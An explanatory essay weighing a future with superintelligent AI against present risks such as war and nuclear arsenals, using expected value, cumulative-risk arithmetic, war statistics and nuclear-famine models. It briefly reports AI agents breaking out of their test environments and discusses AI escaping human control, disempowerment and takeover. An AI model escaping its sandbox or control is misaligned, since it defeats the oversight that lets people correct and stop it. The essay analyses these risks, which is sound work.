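# Comparing a future with superintelligent AI to the risks of the present, such as war

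## What is being compared

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who expect it to arrive disagree about what would follow. Some foresee human extinction, others an end to most disease and poverty, and many think both are possible. Humanity already lives with wars, nuclear arsenals, pandemics and ordinary mortality. Forecasters, strategists, philosophers and economists have worked on parts of the question of whether a world with superintelligence would be worse, and in 2026 the question reached newspaper opinion pages. Their answers differ partly because they compare different things.

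### Where the idea of a singularity comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yet he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper that introduced the intelligence explosion therefore already weighed AI against the dangers of going without it.

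The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence its usual name, the singularity. *Is This the Singularity?* explains that in physics, a singularity is a point at which the equations for spacetime stop making sense. Vinge used the term more loosely to mean that once minds greater than human drive progress, the models people use to think about the future no longer apply. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several possible causes besides AI programs, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain. He also allowed that it might never happen, because hardware progress could level off and leave the world with powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

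A singularity in this sense is a period when AI improves so fast that nobody can use what they know of the world before it to predict much about the world after. A post-singularity future is any long-run outcome once superintelligence exists. Anyone who accepts the first definition has little reason to be certain of either doom or paradise.

Current discussion centres on a narrower version that researchers can at least partly test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and that workforce builds better AI systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, each advance makes the next so much harder that progress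 slows even as the workforce grows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. The best available estimates, from historical data on three subfields of AI, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months could all slow it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

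### A range of futures, and a range of presents

Researchers use the term existential catastrophe for both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential catastrophe into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and treats recoverable disasters as a further category. Humanity is not extinct if a small population survives, and disempowerment need not begin with a sudden disaster.

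Some people think a very bad outcome is almost certain. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the view of MIRI's scientists that building smarter-than-human AI this decade will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. But humans could also survive and still lose control, meaning the ability to correct or stop powerful AI systems. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord compared this situation to that of chimpanzees, intelligent animals whose fate depends on what a more intelligent species decides.

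Control might instead stay with a very small group of humans. Chan and colleagues point out that states, companies and branches of government can check each other only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest. A group that escaped those checks might make its political order practically impossible to change. This is usually called lock-in, and Ord describes it as a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. Vinge went further and suggested that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, asking readers to think of the ways humans relate to animals. The range of outcomes should therefore include vast suffering, though how to weigh it against extinction is a question for moral theory.

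Advanced AI could also have less dramatic outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects whoever builds advanced AI first to dominate everyone else, and another expects human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The third, the "replacement" camp, expects AI to take over a large share of human tasks without reshaping or ending civilisation.

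In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes an optimistic outcome, with cures for all diseases, therapies that reverse ageing, and advice that helps governments avoid war. The same person can hold several of these expectations at once. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) reports that Elon Musk predicts an age of abundance but also sees a 10–20% chance that killer robots will murder everyone.

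A future without superintelligence also ranges from tolerable to terminal. Even without a catastrophe, by Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. Russia and Ukraine have been at war for more than four and a half years, and much larger wars are possible. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) warns that a severe war between NATO and Russia, or between the United States and China, could widen into one of mutual extermination. Ord adds engineered pandemics to the dangers of the next hundred years, along with catastrophes that would leave the survivors as foragers with no way to rebuild.

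### Three questions that people run together

The comparison involves three separate questions: which outcome is more likely, which is worse, and which choice leaves the world better off. Someone can consistently believe that war is the more likely outcome and AI the worse one, and still not know which choice would leave the world better off.

Much popular argument skips to the third by choosing convenient cases. Human extinction is worse than a conventional war, but this is true whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in a billion, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence. A world without disease is also better than a nuclear war, whatever the probability of either. These results depend entirely on the choice of cases, so an opponent can always reverse them, for example by comparing a full nuclear exchange with a future in which AI merely automates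 office work.

A fair comparison covers all the possible outcomes with superintelligence and all those without it, or with it at a later date, along with the probability of each. The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The figures below are invented and cover an imaginary fifty years. They count only deaths from two kinds of catastrophe and assume that at most one of the two occurs.

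| | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 8 billion | 0% | 2% |
| Expected deaths | 200 million | 240 million |

Nuclear war is the likelier catastrophe in both columns, and the AI catastrophe is the worse one. On these numbers, the world does slightly better without superintelligence. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% instead of 2%, expected deaths in the right-hand column would fall to 160 million and the world would do better with superintelligence, though nuclear war would still be likelier and the AI catastrophe still worse. The table also leaves out a great deal, including cured diseases, which would count for the right-hand column, and lock-in, which would count against it. A count of deaths might miss lock-in altogether, because a stable tyranny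 need not kill anyone. It also gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent.

Bostrom makes the same point when he writes that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", since no risk-free baseline exists. One can accept this framing but reject his conclusion that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

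The nuclear row differs between the two columns because AI may change the risk of war, though people disagree about the direction. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help governments coordinate. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid change would probably give states more reasons to start a nuclear war. The risk of war also affects the risk from AI. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war (direct war between the militarily strongest states) would remove perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk, because such wars and the rivalry around them make other dangers worse. Adding "war risk" and "AI risk" as if they were separate will therefore give the wrong total.

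*Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (Jagannathan, 2026), a September 2026 column in India's *Business Standard*, judges the two risks by different standards. Jagannathan argues that a few more nuclear-armed countries would make little difference, since no state has used the bomb in war since 1945, and that unchecked AI is the larger threat. He cites AI agents that broke out of their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, job losses, online crime and the debts of AI companies. He judges nuclear weapons by what has happened but AI by what could happen. Reversing those standards would reverse his conclusion, because the AI incidents he cites are intrusions and scams, while nuclear arsenals could destroy whole countries in a day. He also weighs AI against the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, which is a smaller concern than the arsenals that already exist. His conclusion may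 still be right, and his call for AI rules stronger than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty may be sensible, but his argument establishes neither.

### Yearly risk and cumulative risk

Part of the trouble with Jagannathan's argument is that a long quiet stretch feels like safety. Let *p* be the chance that some disaster strikes in a given year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one disaster is

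1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A risk of 1% a year comes to about 39% over 50 years. Adding up the yearly risks would give 50%, but that counts futures with several disasters more than once. The same calculation shows that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes high yearly risks unlikely but is consistent with a range of low ones. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 1% throughout, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 2% the chance would have been 19%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%.

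The differences among those low figures matter a great deal over decades, although nobody would notice them from one year to the next. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* compares a yearly risk of 2% with one of 0.1%. At 2%, a person should expect a nuclear war within their lifetime, while at 0.1% the world might avoid one for centuries. The chance of a nuclear war over 50 years is about 64% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower.

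The Latecomer cautions that compounding a yearly risk assumes the years are independent, but they are not really independent. Suppose the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. Compounding the average, 1.05%, over 50 years gives 41%. The correct answer is about 34%, found by compounding each rate separately and averaging the results. If those 50 years pass without the event, the lower rate becomes the more credible of the two. The risk itself may also fall if a taboo on using the weapons grows stronger over time. Compounded yearly figures are therefore rough guides, and they are usually too high when the yearly risk is uncertain.

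Even with that caution, if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, however small, the cumulative risk approaches certainty over time. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues along these lines that nuclear catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts, and that each government may still leave the problem to the next.

### State risk and transition risk

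Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk, meaning that the danger builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Building superintelligence is usually seen as a transition risk, a danger that humanity runs once in passing from one situation to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term "step risk", while Ord prefers "transition risk". Waiting always adds to the total danger from a state risk, but it adds nothing to the danger of the transition itself and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

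Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the trade-off with the example of a heart patient. Without bypass surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it keeps adding up. Surgery carries a much larger risk in a single afternoon but, if all goes well, gives the patient many more good years.

To put the two kinds of risk on one scale, find the number of years after which the state risk adds up to the one-time risk. For a yearly state risk *p* and a one-time risk *q*, that number is

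*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction without superintelligence is 0.1%, and building superintelligence carries a one-time extinction risk of 5% but would then end the yearly risk. The break-even point *n* is about 51 years. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives the next 30 years should prefer not to build it, while someone who looks a century ahead should prefer to build it. The value of *n* is very sensitive to these inputs. If the yearly risk is 1%, *n* falls to about 5 years. If superintelligence would only halve the 0.1% risk, *n* rises to a little over 102 years.

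Delay is a third option, and sometimes the best of the three. If ten years of safety work lowered the one-time transition risk from 5% to 3%, and the wait added about one percentage point of state risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 95% to about 96%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* analyzes this tradeoff in general form, and economists have built more detailed models.

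*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, records that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the transition risk of AI. Kenzi Amodei objects in the notes that the state risk may be larger than Bostrom assumed. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars and have found no sign of another civilisation, so something seems to stop life from spreading. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not runaway AI, since an AI that spread across the galaxy would be as visible as its makers. The danger would then more likely be something that strikes before superintelligence. The argument is ingenious but rather fragile, because the obstacle may lie in the past, for example in the origin of life, and, as one reader replied, an AI could destroy its makers without leaving its home planet.

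The more serious doubt is whether AI is a transition risk at all. The forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* raises it, while accepting that nuclear war is a state risk. Making AI safe may be a long and messy process, closer to curing all disease than to curing polio, and a solution that works for one generation of systems might fail for the next. In that case, people would live with AI much as they live with nuclear weapons, under a risk that looks low at any given moment but adds up over decades. If AI brought a one-time risk of 5% and then 0.1% a year, removing a 0.1% yearly risk from war would never offset the initial 5%.

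### The kinds of evidence

Each part of the calculation needs a different kind of evidence. Records of past wars and nuclear close calls give base rates, meaning how often these events have happened, but superintelligence has no such record. Simulations of soot, sunlight and harvests help estimate how bad a nuclear war could be. Scenario studies attempt something similar for AI, with far less physics to rely on. Surveys of experts and of forecasters with proven records give probabilities for both sides of the comparison. Strategic theory and experiments that place AI systems or human players in simulated crises address whether AI makes war more or less likely. Health bodies and governments rank many threats on a common scale, so war can be compared with disease. Moral theories bear on how much each outcome counts, especially whether to include people who might never be born. Economic models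 combine such inputs to calculate how much one-time risk a society should accept, and their results vary widely with those inputs.

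## What the record of past wars and nuclear close calls shows

### Armed conflict in 2025

According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly release, *UCDP* (2026), 65 conflicts in 2025 had a state on at least one side, the most in any year since the data begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen caused at least 1,000 battle deaths within the year, the programme's threshold for a war. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people.

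*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), breaks the total down into about 153,000 deaths in fighting that involved a state, 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, and 14,500 in fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels. By PRIO's figures, the rise from 188,000 deaths in 2024 comes almost entirely from Sudan, although PRIO attributes it to Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan together. Deliberate killings of civilians rose by more than 60,000, which is more than the whole increase, and most of these killings took place in Sudan. Deaths in fighting that involved a state were lower than in 2024 but still very high, with more in the last five years than in the previous twenty.

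Organised violence in 2025 killed about as many people as die of ordinary causes in a day and a half. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people, or 62% of all those who died in battle. War deaths are typically concentrated in a few conflicts like this. War is comparable to the worst fears about superintelligence mainly because of rare, enormous wars, which almost never appear in a single year's count.

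### Why a few wars account for most of the deaths

In the 1940s the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate. He also argued that their sizes follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*⁻ᵅ for some fixed number α.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 (*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, 2019). He reports that the data fit both, at least for wars with 7,061 or more battle deaths. For those wars he puts α at about 1.53, which means the chance that a war exceeds a given number of deaths falls with the 0.53 power of that number. Wars that exceed ten times a given death toll are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare as wars that exceed the toll itself.

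With each tenfold increase in deaths per war, the number of wars therefore falls by a factor of little more than three. The invented figures below use a factor of exactly three.

| Deaths per war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 900,000 |
| 1 million | 3 | 3 million |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million |

The largest of these 40 wars accounts for 71% of the deaths, and the 27 smallest account for 2%. The average war kills about 354,000 people, although most kill 10,000. Without the largest war, the average would be 107,000. If a forty-first war killed 100 million, the average would rise to 2.8 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme events are common enough to dominate the total.

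Clauset illustrates the same pattern with height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with today's average of about 1.7 metres, roughly 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

When α is below 2, as it is here, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of a sample tends to keep rising as more wars enter it. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, point out that this cannot be literally true, since no war can kill more people than exist. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and transformed each death toll *Y* with the formula

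φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)),

where *L* is the smallest toll they count and *H* is the world's population. The formula leaves most tolls almost unchanged but stretches those near *H* towards infinity. Cirillo and Taleb could then fit a standard curve for extreme events and convert the result back. The average they obtained is finite, but at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. A sample of past wars usually contains too few of the very largest, so its average understates the danger.

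No war so far has come close to killing everyone. The deadliest in the data, relative to world population at the time, were the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed about 19% of humanity over several decades. The Second World War killed about 3%, based on a middle estimate of 73 million deaths. That is well below the 10% of people that an event must kill to count as a global catastrophe in many forecasting studies.

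### Whether war is declining

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of almost every kind has declined over the centuries. He emphasized what historians call the long peace, the period after 1945 when the great powers largely stopped fighting one another. He credited effective states, trade and a widening circle of sympathy, among other causes. If he is right, the risk of a giant war is lower than the older record implies, which makes a world without superintelligence safer than it would otherwise seem.

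The ranking of wars from different centuries depends on how their deaths are estimated and scaled. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population at the time. On that measure, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, with a middle estimate of 13 million dead, was worse than the Second World War. Scaled to the population of 2015, the rebellion would have killed about 390 million people and the Second World War about 230 million. But Cirillo and Taleb warn that the rebellion's real toll could be ten times smaller, because the usual figure relied on tax censuses and the rebellion may have reduced the number of tax collectors. At 1.3 million dead, its scaled toll would be 39 million, lower than that of the Second World War.

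Cirillo and Taleb also object to scaling war deaths by population, since it makes old wars look larger and so tends to produce an apparent decline. Clauset adds that dividing by population treats every person on earth as an equal contributor to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The objection seems right when the question is whether the causes of war have weakened, but deaths per head are still the natural measure of a person's chance of dying in a war.

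Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years, even with scaled data. They treated each death toll as a range instead of a single number to allow for unreliable sources, and they say their conclusions would hold even if a third of the data were removed. In a later survey, *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo wrote that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless.

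In work first published in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested whether luck alone could produce the lull in large wars after 1940. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which picks out the deadliest quarter. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical list. He repeated this many times to simulate histories in which the risk of a large war never changes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

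Clauset then extended the simulations into the future, assuming that large wars would continue at the post-war pace of one every 12.8 years. That pace would have to last about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance by the usual statistical standard. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

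The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a more pessimistic view in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against each other, adjusting for how many were in a position to do so, and how far wars escalated once they began. He found that states used force less often after the Cold War, but that wars had not become less prone to escalate, so a small clash could still become a huge war.

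Pinker has answered that in his book he described a past decline and did not promise that it would last. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) looked for a break in the same kind of data using wars of every size, not just the largest, and found that the distribution probably shifted towards less deadly wars around 1950. Clauset himself acknowledges that peace among the European powers may be real, and that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may have hidden it in the world totals.

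These findings conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. Clauset's results make a dramatic fall in the risk of large wars since 1945 unlikely, but the data cover only 95 wars, few of them large, so a statistical test could miss a moderate decline. The risk may therefore have fallen somewhat, but the long peace does not prove that it has gone.

The recent rise in conflicts between states gives some reason for concern. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) notes that civil wars follow the same lopsided size distribution as wars between states but tend to be smaller, and fewer of them are very large. Eight conflicts between states in one year therefore create more chances of a very large war than eight additional civil wars would.

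### The chance of a great-power war this century

If the risk has stayed constant, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. He measures deadliness by battle deaths, 16.6 million in that war, which leaves out most of the civilians who died. A simple calculation gives almost the same result. One of the 95 wars in his data was that large, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, so such a war should come about once in 181 years. That is a yearly chance of 0.55%, or 42% over a century.

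This calculation rests on a single event, so there is little evidence for the figure. The fitted power law uses the other large wars as well and gives about 37%. But moving α up or down by its margin of error of 0.07, with everything else fixed, gives estimates from 23% to 55%.

Not every war between great powers is as large as the Second World War, and the choice of period matters even more when estimating the chance of any direct war between them. A common list of such wars since 1900 has four: the Russo-Japanese War, the two World Wars, and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. Dividing the number of wars by the years in the period gives a yearly rate, and compounding that rate over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 gives the chance of another.

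| Years counted | Great-power wars | Yearly rate | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–2025 | 4 | 3.2% | 91% |
| 1946–2025 | 1 | 1.25% | 61% |
| 1954–2025 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Simple division doesn't work for the bottom row, because 72 years without an event cannot prove that the event is impossible. The usual solution is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely and then updates on the peaceful years. It gives about a 50% chance of great-power war by 2100. That figure is probably too high, since few people would initially consider a 90% yearly risk as plausible as a 1% risk.

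One good reason to give the recent period more weight is that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more dangerous for the governments that would start it. But counts that start in 1946 or 1954 begin just after a war ended, so they tend to give a low rate. If China is not counted as a great power in 1950, the Korean War is left out and the peaceful run lengthens to 80 years. The record supports a substantial chance of great-power war this century, perhaps in the tens of per cent, but it does not support a much more precise estimate.

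### Nuclear close calls

The record of wars is even less help with nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever used the weapons against each other. Researchers therefore study occasions when it might have happened. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its findings in 2026, counts 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. An accident does not necessarily make war more likely. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two thermonuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, which endangered the people below but involved no enemy. In September 1983, by contrast, Soviet satellites wrongly signalled that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, but a different decision could have led to war.

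Twenty-one close calls in 63 years is an average of one every three years. The chance that a close call turns into a nuclear war is unknown, so the table below uses three possible values. It assumes that close calls continue at the same pace.

| Chance that a close call leads to war | Chance of getting through all 21 | Chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% |
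| 1% | 81% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 57% |

The world's survival so far is compatible with every row, though it counts somewhat against the bottom one. People can read the same 21 incidents as luck or as evidence that safeguards or sensible officers did their job, and the count alone cannot settle which reading is right. The count also depends on what governments have disclosed and on which incidents researchers include. *Too Close for Comfort*, a well-known 2014 Chatham House study, listed only 13 cases of near nuclear use.

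The engineer Martin Hellman tried to do better by splitting the path to war into steps. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) he considered one route, a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, a rate of 6% a year. One of the three did so, which gave him a chance of one in three for the next step. He then judged that a crisis of this kind had a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that a first use had a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the steps gives

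0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

at the low end and

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

at the high end, or between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Over 50 years that compounds to between 1% and 22%.

The steps show which assumptions matter most. The early ones have at least a few observations behind them, but all of the 25-fold spread comes from the last two, which have none. Hellman's figures cover only one route to war. In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) map 14, including false alarms, deliberate first strikes, conventional wars that escalate, and nuclear terrorism that one state mistakes for an attack by another. They collected 60 historical incidents as a first step toward estimating the probabilities, but did not estimate the total risk. A fuller map makes it harder to overlook a route, but it also requires many more judgments about events that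 have never happened.

Another objection is that a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back would see a history without one, however high the risk had been. On this argument, the absence of such a war since 1945 is no evidence of safety.

The objection is much weaker if many people would survive a nuclear war. Suppose again that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. After 80 years without a nuclear war, the ordinary calculation lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 18%. If one accepts the objection in full, the probability stays at 50% if a war would have left no observers, and falls to 26% if it would have left half as many. Most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors, so the decades without one are still evidence of a lower risk, though perhaps slightly weaker evidence than they seem. Some philosophers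 reject the objection altogether and would keep the 18% figure.

Close calls partly avoid this difficulty, since people survive to record them. But the difficulty still affects estimates of the most important number, the chance that a close call ends in war, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

Anyone who projects these past rates forward assumes that conditions will stay roughly the same. In 2026 some of the most important conditions changed.

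The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts 9,745 of them in military stockpiles and 4,012 deployed on missiles or with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total fell slightly from 12,241 a year earlier because Russia and the United States were still dismantling old warheads. However, The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports that the number of deployed warheads rose by 100. SIPRI expects the total to start growing too, because dismantlement is slowing and deployment is speeding up.

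LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) gives SIPRI's figures by country. Russia has about 5,420 warheads and the United States about 5,042. China has about 620, up from 600, and has deployed 34, up from 24. India has about 190, and SIPRI judged for the first time that it had deployed some of them, 12 in total. SIPRI estimates that North Korea's arsenal grew from about 50 to 60, while South Korea estimates it at between 80 and 120.

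The United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in 2010 to limit their nuclear arsenals, the two largest in the world. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on at most 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. (SIPRI's counts of deployed warheads are higher than 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.) Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

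Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. President Trump wants China to join any new treaty, but China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

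On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no treaty negotiations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Leaders who talk to each other may handle a false alarm better, but the meeting did not restore nuclear limits or inspections.

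Fewer inspections and more deployed warheads probably make misjudgment somewhat more likely, and larger arsenals make the worst war worse, but none of this yields a new yearly probability. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 2025 without using nuclear weapons, which shows that nuclear weapons do not always prevent a clash between nuclear powers and that such a clash can stay limited. Estimates that use only the years up to 2010 leave out all of these developments.

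### Why superintelligence has no base rate

Every estimate above draws on years in which the disaster could have happened. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, so each year without a nuclear war is at least slight evidence that the yearly risk is low. No superintelligence has existed yet, so the absence of an AI takeover is not the same kind of evidence. With no years of observation, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of disaster in the first year, but that figure comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption.

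Researchers could still build a chain like Hellman's for AI. They would have some data for the early steps, because AI agents have already broken out of their test environments. They would have none for the later steps, which are whether a far more capable system would try to escape human control, whether people could stop it, and what it would do if they could not. Hellman also had to guess his last steps, but he was guessing about governments and weapons that people had watched for decades. The systems in those later AI steps do not exist yet, and today's incidents may be a poor guide to how they would behave.

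More time may not fill the gap. If superintelligence is a transition risk, it can never have a base rate, because the risk will have passed by the time anyone has observed the outcome. If it is a state risk, a record could build up, but only people who survived the early years would have it.

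## What simulations and scenario studies say about the worst cases

There has never been a full-scale nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence. Scientists can still estimate how bad a nuclear war would be, because fire, smoke, sunlight and crop growth follow laws they can study separately. Nobody has an equivalent model of a hostile superintelligence, so researchers write scenarios and ask what an AI would need to carry them out.

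### From warheads to famine

In the worst nuclear scenarios, hunger kills far more people than the explosions do. Soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, causing a nuclear famine. The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues, who linked several models, feeding the output of each into the next.

Each scenario starts with the number of warheads, their explosive power and their targets. In the smallest, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons over cities, each of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In the largest, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and they explode 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each.

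The next step is the fires. The mass of soot that ends up high in the atmosphere is roughly

*S* = *A* × *F* × *c* × *e* × *h*,

where *A* is the area that burns, *F* is the fuel per unit of area, *c* is the share of that fuel consumed, *e* is the soot from each kilogram of burned fuel, and *h* is the share of the soot that climbs above the weather. Errors in these factors multiply. If each of the five could be twice or half its best estimate, the highest possible result would be 1,024 times the lowest, although all five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot from earlier work. Their scenarios run from 5 to 150 teragrams (Tg), and a teragram is a million tonnes.

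Height matters because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere but doesn't fall in the stratosphere. Soot there absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, so it can stay up for years and spread around the globe.

In a climate model, 5 Tg of soot reduces sunlight over the world's cropland by about 10 watts per square metre and lowers the temperature there by up to 1.5 °C. With 150 Tg, the reductions are 130 watts per square metre and 14.8 °C. The cold is worst within two years of the war and lasts more than a decade.

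Xia and colleagues fed this weather into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and changes in the sea into a model of fisheries. Calories from the four crops fall by 7% over the first five years in the 5 Tg scenario, by up to 50% with 47 Tg, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Fish supply too few of the calories people eat to fill the gap. The cold harms northern countries most. In the largest India–Pakistan war, the food available falls by 82% in China and 79% in the United States but by only 18% in India, not counting damage from the bombs themselves.

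To estimate deaths from the calories available, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that stocks run out in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to humans. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and nothing to the rest. The last column of the table shows how many people are left with nothing at the end of the second year, out of a world population of 6.7 billion in 2010.

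| Soot | Weapons | Deaths from the explosions | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

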